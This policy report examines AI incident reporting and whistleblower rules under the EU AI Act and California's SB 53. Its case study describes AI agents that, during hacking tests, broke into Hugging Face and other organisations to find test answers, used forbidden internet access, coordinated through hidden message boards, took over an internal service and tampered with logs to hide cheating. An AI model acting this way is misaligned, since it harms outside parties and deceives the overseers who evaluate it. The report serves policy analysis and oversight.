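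The AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025, four months after the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended one. People with a professional connection to a provider can use it, including contractors, shareholders and board members, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). They can stay anonymous and still answer officials' questions through a secure inbox. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within 7 working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it should report back on what it has done.

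The engineer could use the tool without proving that the company broke the law. The AI Office also welcomes information about activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). Three staff members receive all the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to pass on identifying information. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers and gave some advice on the tool, considers the written rules strong but says it cannot verify how they work in practice.

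Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, but AIWI says this applies only to people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but EU law won't protect her if her employer finds out and fires her. Her main protection is anonymity, which is weak if only five people knew what she reported. The Code of Practice doesn't fill this gap: it mentions not retaliating against people who inform the authorities, but only as one example of a "healthy risk culture".

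California's SB 53 covers many of the people the EU directive leaves out. State law already protected employees who report illegal conduct, and SB 53 made more conduct illegal. A large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its published safety framework, as does any frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this expansion the law's major success, because any employee can report such violations.

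Protection is narrower when nobody has broken the law, covering only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). Courts may have to decide whether that includes, for example, everyone who works on information security. The protection excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them for red-teaming. Earlier drafts covered contractors and board members, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

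The danger must also meet the law's mass-harm definition of catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that this definition excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, whatever their scale. If the engineer warned that criminals could use the model for cyberattacks on hospitals, she would therefore need another basis for protection, such as a reasonable belief that the company had misled the public about its safeguards. New York's general whistleblower law is broader and covers significant harm to even one person.

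An employee fired after making a protected report need only show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. If she wins, she can recover legal fees. The threat of a lawsuit is probably a better deterrent than the state's own penalty for retaliation, which is only $10,000 per violation, or less than 11 minutes of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year.

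Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she must have "reasonable cause" for her belief to be protected from retaliation. If she reports an honest but poorly founded worry and the company identifies her and retaliates, she may have no claim under SB 53.

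It is less clear what happens after a report to the state. LawAI says California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. In an AIWI survey of staff at leading AI companies, described in Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that government would understand and act on their concerns. The unanimous result is striking, even though people who answer a whistleblower group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues.

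SB 53 protects disclosures to authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. It therefore might not have helped three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, even if their account is right. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that the company fired them two days after signing the White House Accord, and that one of them had been a contact for an outside evaluator. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers deny dealing with outsiders in ways that went beyond their jobs. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and takes the researchers' side, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

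SB 53 also does not protect covered employees who report a catastrophic risk to the press. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, then leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. SB 53 now bans contracts that would stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general, but that is narrower than the freedom to criticise the company that Kokotajlo wanted.

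A federal bill, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by protecting staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) thought in August that the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for government employees for decades.

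### Channels for users and the public

The hospital's technicians would have fewer options. They have no professional connection to the model's provider, so they can't use the AI Office's whistleblower tool. The AI Office also has a public complaint form, but the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on general-purpose models. Complainants must also give their names.

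The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate route, open since July 2026, for companies that build products on someone else's model. They can complain that the model's provider broke Articles 53 to 55, but again under their own names, which could be awkward for a small company that depends on that provider.

An ordinary user in the EU therefore has no official form for complaining that a provider hid a serious incident. Under Measure 9.1 of the Code of Practice, signatories tell users about direct channels to the company or the authorities "if available", so the measure doesn't clearly require anyone to set one up. The Code lists reporting forms and anonymous channels only as examples of how a company might monitor its model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, by contrast, require services to give users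 a way to report problems.

California lets anyone report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The online portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* accepts confidential reports from developers and the public. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Public reports must also explain why the event meets the law's high threshold, which is hard for someone without access to the company's internal information.

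*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had had problems with products, in which 81% had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, most complaints will go to the company that runs the app rather than to a government agency, and the model's developer will hear of them only if that company passes them on.

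### Flaw disclosure by outside researchers

Security researchers have long used coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a weakness tells the software's maker privately, gives it a limited time to fix the problem, and then publishes. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports to all the affected companies and helped them agree on timing since 1988. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed extending the idea from security bugs to other flaws in AI models.

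The procedure doesn't transfer perfectly to AI models. A software company can often close a security hole with one patch, but a model's bad behaviour is probabilistic, and retraining may make it rarer without removing it. The researcher and the company may then disagree about whether the flaw has been fixed.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let reporters stay anonymous, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. The same flaw may affect many companies' models. A researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might need a day or more to fill in the forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

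FLARE-AI, the tool that came out of this work, requires six items and prepares one report for every affected developer, coordinator and database. CERT/CC's experts review the reports they receive and arrange disclosure with developers where warranted, as described in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. But when it launched in July 2026, the tool was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

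Some companies pay for reports through bug bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic offer bounties for ways to make their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement prohibits them from disclosing flaws without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. A researcher who finds that the same attack works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor.

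Anthropic also runs a more open programme for reporting attacks that make Claude Fable 5 help with hacking. It pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement, and participants may warn other companies about the attacks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both authors do this kind of work and would benefit from better terms, but their examples are specific enough to take seriously.

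Researchers also take a legal risk, because testing for harmful output usually breaks a company's terms of use. The company could close their accounts or threaten to sue. Longpre and several of the same collaborators have argued for legal protection for good-faith research, often called a safe harbour. Under a typical safe harbour, a company promises not to act against researchers who follow set rules.

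Under the Code of Practice, signatories may not retaliate against independent evaluators for testing or publishing, provided that the evaluators do not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and that they follow the company's disclosure procedure. This protection appears in the part of the Code on evaluators to whom the company gives access, so a researcher with an ordinary account probably can't rely on it.

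Criminals could exploit a wider safe harbour by claiming to be researchers. Rules based on conduct partly address this risk, since someone who used a jailbreak against a hospital would lose the protection. But a company can't always tell criminals from researchers during testing, because both may send the same prompts. Prior registration would make sense for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, as long as the company couldn't reject critics at will.

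Companies cannot waive criminal law, so a tester who makes an image generator produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime, whatever the purpose. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such material.

### Sharing between companies and with the public

Jailbreaks often work on several models, so companies have good reason to warn one another about them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how often the companies warn one another. The agreement may also miss attacks on developers that aren't members.

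The public relies mostly on two collections of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, and its editors check them before publishing. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, mainly searches news reports for incidents and classifies them. Both can help people see what kinds of harm occur, but they can't show how often, because a rise in the count may only mean that journalists are paying more attention. They also seldom contain the logs and technical details that engineers would need to prevent a repeat. Wei and Heim found that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors came from civil society rather than from the companies that hold those details.

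| Channel | Who can report | Who receives the report | Protection for the reporter | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | AI Office | Anonymity; protection from retaliation under EU contracts | Feedback within three to six months |
| SB 53 whistleblower rules | Employees, with wider rights for covered ones | Attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company | Right to sue over retaliation | No set government response |
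| SB 53 internal channel | Covered employees of large developers | The company | Anonymity | Monthly updates; directors see reports quarterly |
| California public portal | Anyone | Office of Emergency Services | Confidentiality | The office may review the report |
| EU channel for downstream companies | Companies that build on a model | European Commission | Confidentiality, but no anonymity | The Commission examines the complaint |
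| Weapons-related bug bounties | Researchers the company accepts | The company | Programme terms | Possible payment; the company controls disclosure |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Organisations that have agreed to take part | Optional anonymity | Each recipient decides |

Neither the AI Office nor California has published figures on the use of its reporting channels. The first incident summary from California's emergency office, due on 1 January, will count a report from the public only if the office chose to review it. The attorney general must produce a separate yearly summary of reports by covered employees, starting at the same time.

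### Which design choices conflict

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. They describe a system by its goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers and how close to harm the event must have come. They also consider whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous and what happens after a report. A government can't make each of these choices separately, because some options undermine others.

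The main conflict is between learning from mistakes and punishing them. Suppose an engineer accidentally switches off a safety filter and switches it back on when she notices an hour later. Other companies could learn from the mistake, but if reporting is voluntary and the report goes to an office that can fine her employer, she and the company have good reason to keep quiet. To encourage such reports, a government can promise not to punish what they reveal, or have an agency without enforcement powers collect them. Wei and Heim conclude that systems rarely achieve both goals, and that a government may need a separate system for each.

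Anonymity encourages people to come forward, but investigators can't question someone they can't reach, and false reports become harder to detect. The AI Office's secure inbox solves much of this problem by letting officials ask questions without learning a name. The public also can't check whether officials acted on confidential reports.

Mandatory reporting is better suited to punishment, and some evidence suggests it changes behaviour. One study cited by Wei and Heim found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10%. In states that exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that then required reporting in such cases saw complaints about breaches fall by about 13%.

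Mandatory reporting rules usually cover only serious harm, which is a small part of what goes wrong. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Voluntary reports can reveal many of the incidents these rules don't cover.

By this standard, the EU has built a system for accountability. The AI Office receives the incident reports and can recommend or impose penalties through the Commission, so companies will probably tell it little more than the law requires. California separates the roles somewhat, since the emergency office collects reports and the attorney general sues. But SB 53 doesn't guarantee that a developer's report will be kept out of a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer would treat a report to the emergency office as a report to the attorney general.

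### What older reporting systems have achieved

American aviation has the best-known reporting system designed for learning. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The government then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs because it doesn't regulate airlines.

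Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports about mistakes and hazards to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator, the FAA, generally can't use the reports to punish them. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. ASRS has received more than 2 million reports since it began, an average of about 40,000 a year, and regularly issues warnings about the hazards reported. Nobody knows how many crashes it has prevented, and because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how common a mistake is.

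Reporting in aviation can be very complete when several groups contribute. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the FAA, through a main system and at least ten others. But airlines find physical evidence of many such collisions, whereas misuse of a chatbot may leave no evidence that the victim can see.

Medical devices are an example of mandatory reporting at high volume. In 1986 congressional auditors found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress later required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA now receives more than 2 million device reports a year, and manufacturers submit about 90% of the reports in its central database, according to an analysis cited by Wei and Heim.

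Even with that many reports, the public can miss a pattern. For years the FDA let some manufacturers file summaries in a database hidden from the public. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. The FDA then ended the programme and released the data, and in 2021 it tightened its rules for staplers used inside the body. Periodic summaries of AI near misses would save work, but they could hide a similar pattern if only officials saw them.

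Automated vehicles are closer to AI models, because the manufacturer often learns of a failure from its own data. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Its first release, covering about ten months, listed 392 crashes with driver assistance, of which 273 involved Teslas. This didn't show that Teslas were more dangerous, because Tesla had many such cars on the road and received crash data from them automatically, while other manufacturers often had to wait for a customer or the police to tell them. AI developers with good monitoring could also look worse than their rivals because they detect more incidents.

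The robotaxi company Cruise also filed incomplete reports under the vehicle rules. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company recalled 950 cars to change their software, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty. The omission was hard to hide because the crash left witnesses, video and an injured person. If an AI company left the worst part out of a report, people outside the company might have no way to notice.

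Reports about vehicles are also easier to interpret because regulators can compare crashes with miles driven, although they often lack good mileage figures. AI has no obvious equivalent to miles driven, since a million requests for recipes don't carry the same risk as a million requests for working software.

The aviation model may be the hardest to copy, although people often recommend it for AI. A pilot who makes a mistake fears losing her licence, and the FAA can promise that she will keep it. An AI engineer is more likely to fear losing her job or her shares, and no regulator can simply remove that risk. Aviation unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, while AI companies have almost no unions. AI developers also compete over the technical details that a useful report would contain.

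The railway industry's copy of ASRS shows how much such a system depends on companies joining. NASA runs it too, with similar confidentiality, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and some participants left because they thought it ineffective. An AI version would involve fewer companies, perhaps the 5 to 15 that the Code's drafters expected the systemic-risk duties to cover. But with so few, if one company refused to join, the system could leave out one of the most capable models in the world.

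## The 2026 agent incidents as a test of the reporting rules

Between July and September 2026, three cases became public in which AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were developing got into other people's websites or computer systems. The reporting duties of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 were already in force. The EU's rules fit these cases badly because lawmakers wrote the rules mainly for models on the market.

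### The breach of Hugging Face

*Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July by Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself, partly with AI tools, and had reported it to law enforcement. It did not know which model the agent system had used.

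Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had been taking a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, and had gone looking for the answers on Hugging Face. An unreleased research prototype did most of it, and the model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that the trouble had started two months earlier:

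| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test; the on-call team advises that it can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
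| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

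According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of them in May. The technical report concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A company's reporting deadline depends on what it knows, so it matters that one team had information the leaders lacked.

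*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reported that a European Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. If that includes OpenAI's part in the breach, the company told the Commission within about a day of making the connection. OpenAI was also contacting the owners of other online services where its agents had used people's accounts.

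### The German wiki

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a community-edited German-language site for programmers. Two outside researchers had found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. The researchers, Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, counted more than 15,000 edits. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had used the site as a message board to trade answers on a timed test, and that volunteers soon found more such sites.

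OpenAI acknowledged the case on 5 September and said that such incidents called for more transparency (Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026)). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the agents were on the wiki for about two months in the spring, none of the monitoring in place caught the takeover, and OpenAI's leadership knew about it for weeks before the company said anything. Leadership could have known despite the monitoring failure if OpenAI found the activity afterwards, for example in its reviews of old training and test runs after the July breach.

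Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, criticised the company's silence. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. That is true, but OpenAI could have published a separate notice. In late July it had said publicly that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the breach. The wiki takeover may well be consistent with that statement, but readers could not have learned from it that thousands of agents had occupied someone else's website.

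OpenAI also sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed this about two weeks after the story broke, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived.

### Anthropic's model and three organisations

Anthropic announced on 31 July that its models had hacked into three other organisations (Fortune, 2026). Claude had reached the internet during testing, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The public learned of this case from Anthropic, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, but the Commission had already heard about it.

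### Models that never reach the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it, paid or free, for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying concludes from these definitions that the law has a loophole for the models that went wrong.

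Other lawyers and researchers disagree. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that leading developers usually build their internal models into working systems. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

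The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* gives the example of a financial firm whose staff use a model to produce advice for clients. That model counts as placed on the market, even though the clients never use it themselves. The exception would cover a model that only helps employees draft internal reports.

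A prototype taking a hacking test is closer to the second example, at least until it attacks someone. The Act also defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use to a deployer or for the company's own use "in the Union", and OpenAI does much of its research in California. Apollo Research's argument would be stronger for a model that engineers in Dublin use every day to build their company's products.

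The breach is easier to bring under the Act through GPT-5.6 Sol, which was presumably already on sale. OpenAI described only the prototype as "pre-release" and said that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents played a smaller part, but they repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset. If the model was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI was its provider and the definition's exclusion for prototypes did not apply to it.

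Third, the Commission could treat the prototype and a released model as one model that was already on the market, if both came from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training). Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, everything a provider develops from one such run counts as the same model.

### The research exemption

Even if a model meets the definition, Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" from the Act before the model is on the market or in service. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper by Küsters for the German think tank Centre for European Policy, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because the evaluation was internal and the model mainly responsible was unreleased. Küsters adds that this gap will recur because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Apollo Research also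 reads Article 2(8) as covering research and testing before any deployment, internal or external.

The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which Article 3(57) defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, in order to gather data. Read literally, this definition doesn't include the break-in at a real company, because OpenAI meant the agents to stay inside a simulated environment. A laboratory test that reaches the real world by accident would therefore keep the exemption that a planned real-world test loses. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have wanted this result, but a court might still hesitate to rewrite the definition.

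Article 2(8) also does not protect further tests of a model that is already on the market, because it covers only activity "prior to" release. This is another reason GPT-5.6 Sol matters. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act's text supports them best on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the prototype had acted alone, Küsters would probably be right.

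The Commission may be able to act without settling this point. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc. Article 55(1)(b) supports that argument, since it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. But Article 2(8) applies to the whole Act, including Article 55. The Commission would therefore have to show that the failure concerned a model already on the market, or that the provider's duties for its released models also apply in the laboratory where it builds their successors.

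### Whether anyone suffered a listed harm

An event counts as a serious incident only if it also leads to one of the harms listed in the Act. For the Hugging Face breach, the harms that fit best are serious harm to property and a violation of fundamental-rights rules. Agents downloaded four private code repositories, and Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials. But it found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform.

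*Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (OECD, 2026) carries an automated label classifying the breach as a direct harm to property. The label has no legal weight, and the OECD does not present such labels as its official view. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. A court could accept the clean-up cost as harm to property and still decide that the harm wasn't serious.

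The fundamental-rights route to reporting depends on whether the agents accessed personal data. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had accessed any customer or partner data. If they had, the breach might also count as a violation of data-protection rules.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is clearer than the Act because it explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches. Their voluntary commitment therefore gives a firmer basis for a report, at least for a model that the Act covers.

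The wiki takeover is much harder to classify. The Next Web reports that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Its earlier article, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the case fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. OpenAI's report to the Commission may therefore have been voluntary, in which case no deadline applied and the report can't have been late.

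In Anthropic's case, the answer depends on what its model did inside the three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the phrase "unauthorised access", which could mean anything from opening one account to copying a whole database.

The Commission has also asked whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not say where the harm must occur, but its definition of systemic risk refers to the EU market. The German wiki case has the most obvious European link but involved the least harm.

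### When the clock started

Under the Code, OpenAI had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of its model's involvement. It learned of that involvement on 20 July, so its report was due by 25 July. If the Commission official's account is right, OpenAI told the Commission at least four days early, although an informal message may not have contained everything the Code requires in a first report.

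On a stricter reading, the reporting period could start earlier, on 17 July. By then OpenAI knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face and that its own agents had recently taken over an internal service during hacking tests. A careful company might have checked for a link that day. The deadline would then have been 22 July, so OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July would still not have been late.

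The signs in May and June can't have started the reporting period for this breach, because the breach hadn't happened yet. At most they were near misses, which signatories don't have to report separately. If the rules had required a report of the compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July, the AI Office would have had about six days' notice before agents entered Hugging Face. Its small safety team probably couldn't have done much in that time, but it could have asked why OpenAI was about to resume the tests.

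The wiki case is harder to judge without knowing when OpenAI filed. If its leadership learned of the takeover on 15 August and the Commission considered it serious harm to property, the Code's 15-day deadline would have expired on 30 August, several days before Reuters published its story. A report filed only after that would have been late. If OpenAI filed in August, it may have met its duty to the regulator without telling the public.

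### The US state laws

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. It has no equivalent of the EU's market test, since a model can count as a frontier model before anyone outside the company uses it. But it sets a much higher bar for harm. Nobody died or was physically injured in the Hugging Face breach, so the only reporting category that could apply is the one for models that deceive their developer.

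Arnold and Llerena go through that category element by element. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had just used every available means to pass the test. The exception for tests designed to bring out deception arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill. They think the third element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy.

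A duty to report now looks more likely than it did in July, because later evidence shows fairly plain deception of the developer. OpenAI's technical report says that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate the breach for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, also describes attempts to tamper with logs.

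The third element is also a closer call than Arnold and Llerena suggest. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The breach fits both descriptions, but it lacked the mass harm that the definition also requires. A company could honestly decide that stealing test answers did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of such harm, though OpenAI's own description of the breach as a "warning shot" would make that decision harder to defend.

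If California required a report, OpenAI had until 4 August to send a short description of what happened. Arnold and Llerena list many questions that such a report could leave unanswered, including how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI answered both questions in a voluntary report in late August.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August, two days after Anthropic's announcement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers must address. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and, if necessary, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

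The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that a provider can also be fined for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. A company therefore risks a fine if it ignores the Commission's questions because it believes the research exemption protects it.

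On 29 August the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed the first information requests. They went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu. Virkkunen later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

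OpenAI's report on the wiki became public next, in September. Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. The Next Web called OpenAI's report the first serious incident report of the new enforcement period. That may overstate the case, since it is doubtful that the takeover legally counted as a serious incident.

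In October the AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking cases. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that on 16 November the AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders, on its enforcement work and on recent incidents.

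Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had announced no proceedings or fines.

The companies may argue that the Commission cannot fine them for anything that happened before 2 August, when its power to fine began. The duties had applied for a year by then, but both hacking cases happened before that date. The wiki case might be different because, if OpenAI owed a report and already knew about the takeover, it was still failing to report in August after the Commission's power began.

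### Who supplied the facts

Hugging Face discovered the breach but couldn't identify the attacker without evidence that OpenAI held. On 20 July the two companies compared their evidence and found the same stolen credentials in both sets. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server. A regulator that received reports from both victims and developers could make such matches earlier. The AI Act does not require victims to report to the AI Office, and Hugging Face's report to the police was unlikely to reach the office quickly.

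Nearly everything the public knows about the causes came from OpenAI, and the explanation changed with each account. The July statement presented the breach as one test that had gone wrong. In early August, two OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had built a shared message board, lost it when OpenAI cleaned up the system, and rebuilt it within days. Küsters concluded from that talk that OpenAI had noticed the board only through the outage, about two months after it appeared. The technical report then revealed that a team had seen some of the activity in May. A law that required only a short first report might have left officials with the July explanation.

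Outside investigators could check some of OpenAI's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI chose those dates as the scope of the incident, which left out the warning signs in May and June. The investigators could study how the agents behaved during the breach much better than how the company had missed the earlier signs.

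People outside the companies could find the evidence in the wiki case because the agents had left it on a public website, but outsiders could not see the message board inside OpenAI. Anthropic's case is the least publicly verified of the three, because the main account of it is the company's own.

### Proposed remedies

Küsters wants the Commission to explain how developers should report serious incidents that happen during tests before release. It could do so in the Code, in guidance on Article 55 or through a separate mechanism. This would be quick, but neither the Code nor guidance can override Article 2(8). Companies could promise to report such incidents, but the EU would need to amend the Act to require them to do so. Küsters also points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

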